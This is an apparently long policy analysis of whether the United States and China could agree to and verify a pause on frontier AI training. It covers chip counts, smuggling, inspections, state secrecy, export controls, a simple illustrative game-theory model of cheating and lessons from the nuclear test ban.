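Foreign governments would first want to know how many AI chips China has. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country by late 2025. The estimate excludes chips imported legally or made in China. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a million could complete about 35.

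The width of the range matters more to an inspector than either end, because it spans 900,000 smuggled chips and a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 290. If China registered 300,000 smuggled chips, nobody could tell from the records whether that was all of them. Chinese officials might not know either, since the owners have good reasons not to report them. An amnesty could help, and the draft would let governments buy the chips or let owners keep them in a monitored building. Challenge inspections would do less, because the draft allows only 20 a year in each country. If all the smuggled chips were in separate clusters of 290, there would be between 340 and 3,400 sites to visit, though most of the chips are probably in much larger data centres, which are easier to find.

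The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's draft export rule is another clue to the country's computing capacity. Officials may expect Chinese companies to reach it soon, although they may simply have copied the American figure. By the arithmetic above, reaching it would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, whether in China or rented abroad.

Huawei's chips are harder for foreigners to count than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's pass through companies in Taiwan and the United States that have their own records. The draft treaty acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. That supply chain's records are in China, so an American inspector would need to be at the factory and follow each chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips, is one of the draft's examples of a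 cluster that owners must register. If each chip did three-quarters of the work of an H100, one such system could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, so a single untracked system would be enough for a violation.

The treaty would give China access to foreign chips but take away much of its chance to catch up in making its own. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so Chinese companies could presumably buy the Nvidia chips that American export controls now keep from them, as long as they installed them under supervision. But the limits on research would cover better chips and better ways of making them, and any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need American consent.

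A Chinese company could also rent chips in a third country. If that country had joined the treaty, inspectors could monitor the data centre there, and the draft makes each state responsible for its part of a project that crosses borders. A country outside the treaty would leave a gap, but a small one if it could not buy more chips. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing would not need every country to join. This seems right for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which few countries could host, but less convincing for 290 chips that arrived before the treaty began.

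### Secrecy and access in China

The Chinese state could probably find the large clusters in China quickly. It can search buildings, check electricity records and order companies to report their chips, and the companies would have little scope to refuse. The same powers would help the state hide its own project. A thorough domestic search is therefore good evidence that private companies are complying, but weak evidence that a laboratory run by the army is.

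China has experience with international inspectors. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes routine visits to industrial sites, and it has an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency covering some civilian nuclear facilities. But unlike the Soviet Union, it has never had an arms control treaty with the United States that put American inspectors inside its sensitive sites. MIRI's draft would require American inspectors at every training run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation that three chips can complete in 100 days. That could mean a foreign official in many university laboratories. A higher monitoring threshold would make the treaty easier for China to accept and would reduce safety fairly little in the first year or two.

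State secrecy would be the main obstacle to the methods that are ready soonest. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, even if they are not classified as state secrets. An engineer in Shenzhen who told an American inspector about an undeclared cluster could risk prison. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, forbid retaliation and offer asylum. But a government running a secret project would be unlikely to honour the first two protections, and asylum would help only people who could leave the country. Chinese teams are also fairly small. The papers for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 list 199 and 168 authors, compared with 470 contributors to GPT-5, so fewer people could report a secret run.

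The draft treaty would allow lighter inspection of sites important to national security, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. This is probably necessary, because neither military would give a rival free access to its computer rooms. But a government that wanted to cheat would put the forbidden run at one of these sites. Sensors and taps would be most useful there, since they could detect whether the chips were training a model without revealing what else they did, but these methods are the furthest from being ready.

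### The same tests in the United States

American data centres would be easier for China to find. Many of the largest are public knowledge, and companies have commercial reasons to announce them. But the United States also has far more AI chips than a small run needs, so inspectors could lose track of 290 chips there too. Chinese inspectors would worry less about smuggling and more about classified sites. American intelligence agencies and armed forces may have large computers that are not used for AI, and China would want proof of that.

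China would also depend on records kept by Nvidia, an American company, and TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, an island Beijing claims. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An American government that wanted to divert some chips could still try to persuade a friendly supplier to leave them out of its records. China could protect itself by having its own inspectors in the factories, as the United States would need to do at Huawei.

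Security features built into chips create distrust on both sides, because American officials would have to believe that Huawei had not left a way around them, and Chinese officials would have to believe the same of Nvidia. The draft would also allow switches that turn chips off remotely. China is unlikely to be comfortable with an American-designed switch in its data centres, particularly while the United States is restricting its supply of chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip methods, and see devices attached to the outside of existing chips as a possible alternative.

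Whistleblowers have better prospects in the United States than in China because they can go to the press, Congress or the courts. But Baker and colleagues cite reporting that a leading AI company suppressed whistleblowers, and an American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified project could be prosecuted for espionage. Both countries would have to change their laws before their citizens could safely report to the other side.

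The United States has also been wary of inspections on its own soil. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If the United States kept a similar right under an AI treaty, China would want one too, and both countries could then refuse the inspections that mattered most.

The treaty could face legal challenges in American courts that it would not face in Chinese ones. The US government might owe compensation to owners whose chips it moved, and the limits on research could conflict with constitutional free speech protections. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the state can make privately developed ideas secret. A ban on publishing a more efficient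 training method would raise the same question. A ceiling on compute would be easier to defend in court because it restricts how companies use their computers without limiting what researchers can publish.

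## Whether rivals with different priorities would agree to a pause and keep it

Better inspection raises the chance of catching a government that breaks a pause. The chance needed to deter cheating depends on what the government would gain by it and how much it fears a catastrophe. But inspection only helps if governments sign an agreement, and in late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was asking for a pause. The companies that build frontier models wanted different things.

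### What the governments and companies want

Trump has refused to slow down, but his statements on regulation are not entirely consistent. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good". But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Joint testing standards might count as moderate, but he would probably consider a halt to training, agreed with Beijing and checked by foreign inspectors, to be globalist regulation. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he will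 find it hard to accept an agreement that lets neither country win.

Some American politicians disagree with him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One representative is far from a majority, but Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor would have to maintain a long pause.

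Beijing wants to keep developing AI, to keep it under control, and to have an equal part in writing the rules. It also wants the United States to stop restricting its companies. In October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and replied that China gives equal emphasis to development and security, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States and worries much less about terrorists with dangerous models.

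Anthropic has the most detailed position among the American companies. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, and he also wants tighter chip controls on China. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Anthropic published a report in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, warning that Chinese laboratories could use smuggled or rented chips and distillation to cut the American lead to a few months. Altman also supports a slower pace.

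The positions of the other three American developers are less clear. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed Amodei's first essay. He also signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause, but he founded xAI the same year, so his signature is a poor guide to what his company will do. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wants researchers to leave the "default path", which is more a warning than a proposed rule. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". That might explain why Google would not stop alone, but it doesn't indicate what Google would do if everyone stopped.

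None of the leading Chinese companies appears to have publicly called for a pause. They usually complain about chips, and they compete fiercely with one another. Around the 2026 Lunar New Year, Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released upgraded models and Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users, according to *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (Remler 2026). A Chinese company that voluntarily stopped training would lose ground to its domestic rivals before it lost any to OpenAI. So Beijing would have to impose a pause on Chinese companies, as Washington would on American ones.

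### How far behind China is

| Source | Date | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, cited by Fudan University | January 2026 | "A matter of months" |
| Stanford's AI Index, cited by Fudan University | March 2026 | 2.7% on Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes |
| McGuire | Before the May 2026 summit | Eight months |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
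| Trump | November 2026 | "A lot" |

The estimates in months agree fairly well, and *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the gap as "mere months". The Arena figure looks much smaller, but nobody can convert it into time, and people who vote on chat answers may not notice a difference in hacking or research ability. Company-published benchmarks have a similar problem. According to Remler, Zhipu's GLM-5, released on 11 February, scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Those two models were less than three months old, but comparing released models leaves out whatever the American companies were still testing. All the estimates from the first half of the year also predate GPT-6 Astra.

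The gap is much wider in the resources needed to build the next models. McGuire expects China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, according to Fudan University. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports. But China leads in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, according to Stanford. Energy matters because large data centres need so much of it.

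If American laboratories gave up an eight-month lead by pausing while a Chinese one secretly continued at its old pace, the Chinese laboratory would catch up in about eight months, so inspectors would have roughly that long to detect it. A hidden project would probably be smaller and slower, which might give them more time. China would have no such margin, because an American laboratory that cheated would extend its lead from the first day. Beijing therefore has at least as much reason as Washington to insist on inspections, though it has shown less enthusiasm for them.

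### A sprint to general AI, or wide use

Drawing on Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in an article for the Sinica Podcast that Beijing puts AI's long-term development ahead of "a sprint race" to build the most advanced model. In her view, China is in a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries run on, who sets the rules and whose industries use AI best. American supporters of racing, by contrast, often assume that China is sprinting towards general AI, meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work.

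The strongest evidence that China's government is not desperate to reach the frontier first is that China did not buy advanced American chips when it had the chance. In May 2026, Reuters reported that the American government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 750,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, enough for 26 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. As of May, none had reportedly reached China, which CSIS attributes to the Party's restrictions on purchases. In November, Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders".

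There are other explanations, though. The American terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Beijing may also have wanted to protect demand for Huawei's chips. A country that gives up computing power now to build its own supply may still be racing, but on a longer timescale.

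Remler argues that China is racing. He writes that the Party regards technology as the main arena of international competition, and that the latest Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, above quantum computing and fusion. His report also describes a policy of moving civilian advances into the military. One company, Z.ai, plans to build a self-training system, which is hard to describe as mere adoption. But much of Remler's evidence concerns surveillance, exports and industrial use, and one of his main examples, the AI Plus initiative, is a programme to spread AI through government and the economy. This evidence shows that China takes AI very seriously, but not that it wants to be the first to build general AI.

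The Chinese state probably gives priority to using AI and to self-reliance, while some companies are trying to reach the frontier and the state is happy to let them. A government with these priorities would lose less from a limit on training than one that had staked everything on general AI, since its factories and hospitals could go on using existing models. But it also has a reason to prefer that the Americans keep going, because Chinese companies learn from American models and a pause would leave them with nothing new to imitate.

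### An illustrative model of cheating

A simple model helps to show which of these differences matter. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

In a simple model, two sides compete to build the most powerful AI. For each side, winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. If they race, a given side wins with probability w, and a catastrophe happens with probability p. A pause is worth 10w to that side because it keeps the same chance of winning without the risk of catastrophe. If that side cheats, the chance of catastrophe is again p. The other side detects the cheating with probability d, and then both race. Otherwise, the cheat wins.

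Cheating is therefore worth 10(1 − d) + 10wd − 100p. Keeping the pause pays if 10w is at least as large, which simplifies to:

p ≥ 0.1(1 − w)(1 − d)

If the leading side has a 70% chance of winning, faces a 1% chance of catastrophe, and expects inspectors to catch half of all cheating, keeping the pause is worth 7 to it. Cheating is worth 5 + 3.5 − 1 = 7.5, so it cheats. If inspectors catch 80%, cheating is worth 6.6, so it keeps the pause. The table gives the lowest chance of detection at which each side complies.

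| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Leader (w = 0.7) | Trailing side (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, neither side needs monitoring, because cheating is too dangerous even if it is certain to go undetected. At 1%, both sides need a lot of monitoring, and the trailing side needs more because cheating would turn its poor chance of winning into a certainty. This is a practical problem because the trailing side is China, where state secrecy makes inspection harder.

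Each leader's decision depends on the p that leader believes. Someone who considers AI almost entirely good presumably puts it very low, and no inspection system now available could reliably catch 93% of cheats. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a pause as much as better sensors would. The detection rate needed also depends on the value of winning. If China cares mostly about wide use of AI and values winning at 5 instead of 10, the rate it needs at p = 1% falls from 0.86 to 0.71. American officials would have to believe this about China before they accepted weaker inspections.

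The model's assumptions favor signing. A pause is worth 10w to each side, so both prefer it to a race whenever p is above zero. But a trailing side might think that a pause freezes it in second place. If it values the pause at 1 instead of 3, it will sign only if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% or more. The model also treats losing as no worse than missing the prize, while Chinese and American officials both talk as if losing would be much worse than that. If each side fears its rival's victory enough to value losing at −10, the detection needed at p = 1% rises to 0.83 for the leader and 0.93 for the trailing side.

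The model leaves out several other things. Inspectors make mistakes, and a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping. One secret project may be less dangerous than an open race between two countries, or more dangerous if its engineers skip safety tests to stay hidden. The model also omits elections, third countries and companies that cheat without their government's knowledge. It covers a single decision, but governments would face the choice again every year as better algorithms made secret runs smaller.

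### What the nuclear test ban suggests

China has accepted a strategic limit before while it was behind, when it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. It had carried out 45 tests since October 1964, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It announced a moratorium after its last test, on 29 July, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, on the day the treaty opened for signature. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has never entered into force, yet its monitoring network has not reported a Chinese nuclear explosion since the moratorium began.

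This is encouraging for a pause, because a country can apparently keep a promise for decades without being legally bound by it. The timing is less encouraging, because China kept testing during the negotiations and stopped when another test was worth much less to it. Outside analysts generally think its last tests completed designs for smaller warheads. China also bargained hard over inspections. The final text requires 30 votes in a council of 51 for an on-site inspection, up from a simple majority in earlier drafts.

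In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, which had no bomb yet, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to protect their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the following year and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Chinese newspapers made much the same accusation about Amodei's essay in 2026. If China behaves towards AI as it did towards nuclear weapons, it will refuse a pause while it is catching up and consider one after it has built what it needs.

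The test ban also shows how a dispute over a small violation can drag on. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out an explosive nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and tried to hide the seismic signal. China denied this and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. But the network can reliably detect only explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a much smaller one. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force.

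A pause would probably produce accusations like this fairly often, because a training run just above a low compute limit is like a very small nuclear explosion. In several other ways, the comparison with nuclear testing makes an AI pause look easier than it would be. A large nuclear test shakes the ground on other continents, whereas a large training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. A state that cheats with one small test learns a little about its warheads and still faces its rival's arsenal, while a state that cheats on AI might gain a system that speeds up all its later research. Nobody made money from nuclear tests, but OpenAI and Moonshot sell the results of their training runs, so a pause would have well-funded opponents from the start.

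### Chip controls as pressure and as an obstacle

McGuire believes that China will not negotiate in good faith until it is further behind in AI. He sees three ways to change its mind: loosen the chip controls and hope it cooperates, wait for a disaster, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. If Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls, he argues, the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then see American AI as a profound threat and want an agreement that limited it, even modestly. China would also be more likely to keep the agreement, for fear that the United States, with its better AI, would detect cheating and retaliate.

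McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he worked on AI, has some evidence for his view. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions to the United States for part of the Soviet decline. He adds that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats. China's greater interest in talks after Mythos also supports his view.

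The rule that Washington issued on 16 November 2026 is close to what he asked for. It targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of processing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

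In 100 days, 750 H100s could complete a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3 needed. For Chinese companies that rent American chips in a single foreign data centre, the rule therefore works rather like a low limit on training compute, which they can exceed only with a licence. It also requires data centre operators to identify their customers' owners and keep records, which could help verify a pause. But Beijing presumably sees the rule as a one-sided pause, because it limits only China and other countries that Washington distrusts, while American companies can train models of any size.

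The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the two countries' talks on AI safety. The researchers at Fudan University had written in May that chips were the most consequential and easily verified test of each side's sincerity in those talks, and by that test Washington failed in November.

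Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump in person at the airport and agreed to more cooperation on AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that he did so because Beijing knew divisions inside the administration had produced the rule, and needed Trump's goodwill to prevent more controls. So the controls did not end the dialogue, but they also did not bring China closer to limiting its training. Three weeks is too short, however, to judge a strategy that McGuire expects to work through a growing lead.

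Other reasons to doubt that strategy are stronger. In 1963 China was much further behind in nuclear weapons than it is now in AI, and it responded by building a bomb. McGuire says that China will not agree while it thinks it can catch up, so the lead would have to look permanent, and a two-year lead may not look permanent. In the illustrative model, widening the lead until the two sides' chances of winning are 90% and 10% removes the leader's temptation to cheat at p = 1%, but it raises the probability of detection needed to deter the trailing side from cheating, from 0.86 to 0.89. McGuire could reply that American AI would make detection more likely, but he says that an agreement today would be "impossible to verify" and offers no evidence that better models would solve the problem.

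His plan also gives China little reason to make concessions. He wants to leave export controls out of the dialogue, so nothing Beijing offered on safety would get them lifted. China's only gain would be limits on American AI, which Trump opposes and which the United States might see no need for if it were two years ahead. Keeping chips off the agenda would be difficult anyway, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade and AI talks, and they prepared the AI session planned for 27 November through the trade channel, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

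The controls reduce trust, but they do not make a pause impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each restricted the other's access to its technology, and they relied on satellites and inspectors because they did not trust each other. The controls convince Chinese officials that Washington wants them to lose, which makes losing seem worse to them, and they make it hard to believe that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. Both effects would shrink if Washington published conditions for removing the controls. McGuire is probably right that fear of American AI helps to persuade China to negotiate, but Washington would then need something to offer.

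### Narrower agreements

A narrower agreement could work where a general pause would not, because each side would gain less by breaking it. Suppose the two countries agreed to test whether an AI model helps to make biological weapons, and not to publicly release any that fail. A side that cheated would gain little beyond some sales. If the prize in the model is set to 1 instead of 10, neither side needs monitoring at p = 1%. McGuire accepts that both countries share an interest in preventing the release of such models. However, this agreement would burden China more, because its companies rely on open weights.

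Military agreements seem less promising outside nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks nuclear command is probably the only military use of AI where both countries would willingly give up an advantage.

Another option is a high ceiling on training compute, set a little above the largest run so far. American companies would reach it first, and Chinese companies could keep growing for a while, so China could not say that the pause froze it in second place. Inspectors could also detect violations more easily. Washington would dislike the ceiling because American companies would give up part of their lead. To accept it, a president would have to believe that the next generation of models was more dangerous than a Chinese laboratory catching up.

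The two governments could also prepare an agreement that neither would sign today. McGuire points out that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline and the first test ban followed within nine months. He treats this as a reason for pessimism, since China has had no comparable crisis. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and they finished the 1963 treaty in less than two weeks because most of the arguments were familiar. Technical talks on how to count chips or define a training run might seem pointless for years, then save months of negotiation after an accident. They would not help if the first serious accident were too destructive to recover from.

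### Paying the trailing side

Compensation could reduce the trailing side's temptation to cheat. Suppose China received a benefit worth 2 for as long as it kept the pause and lost it if inspectors caught it cheating. At p = 1%, the probability of detection needed to deter China would fall from 0.86 to 0.67, the same as for the leader. But the leader gains only 1 from avoiding a race at that level of risk, so it would not give up 2 to provide this benefit. Compensation works only if the leader gives up less than China receives, or if the leader believes the danger is greater.

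Chips are an obvious thing to offer China in return for a pause, because Nvidia would profit from the sale. But anyone breaking the pause would also need chips, so inspectors would have to monitor them after delivery. The H200 licences show how such an offer can fail. China objected to American testing of the chips and to Washington's share of the revenue, and the researchers at Fudan University doubt that it would accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market. Inspection might be less humiliating under a treaty that also applied to American data centres. Other benefits, such as lower tariffs or access to American models for medicine, would carry less risk, though Beijing might not consider them worth giving up its place in the race.

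Trump has suggested that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He did not tie the sale to Chinese action on safety. Doing so might have given Beijing a reason to discuss limits on training, but as it stands, China can wait for the chips while its companies continue to train.
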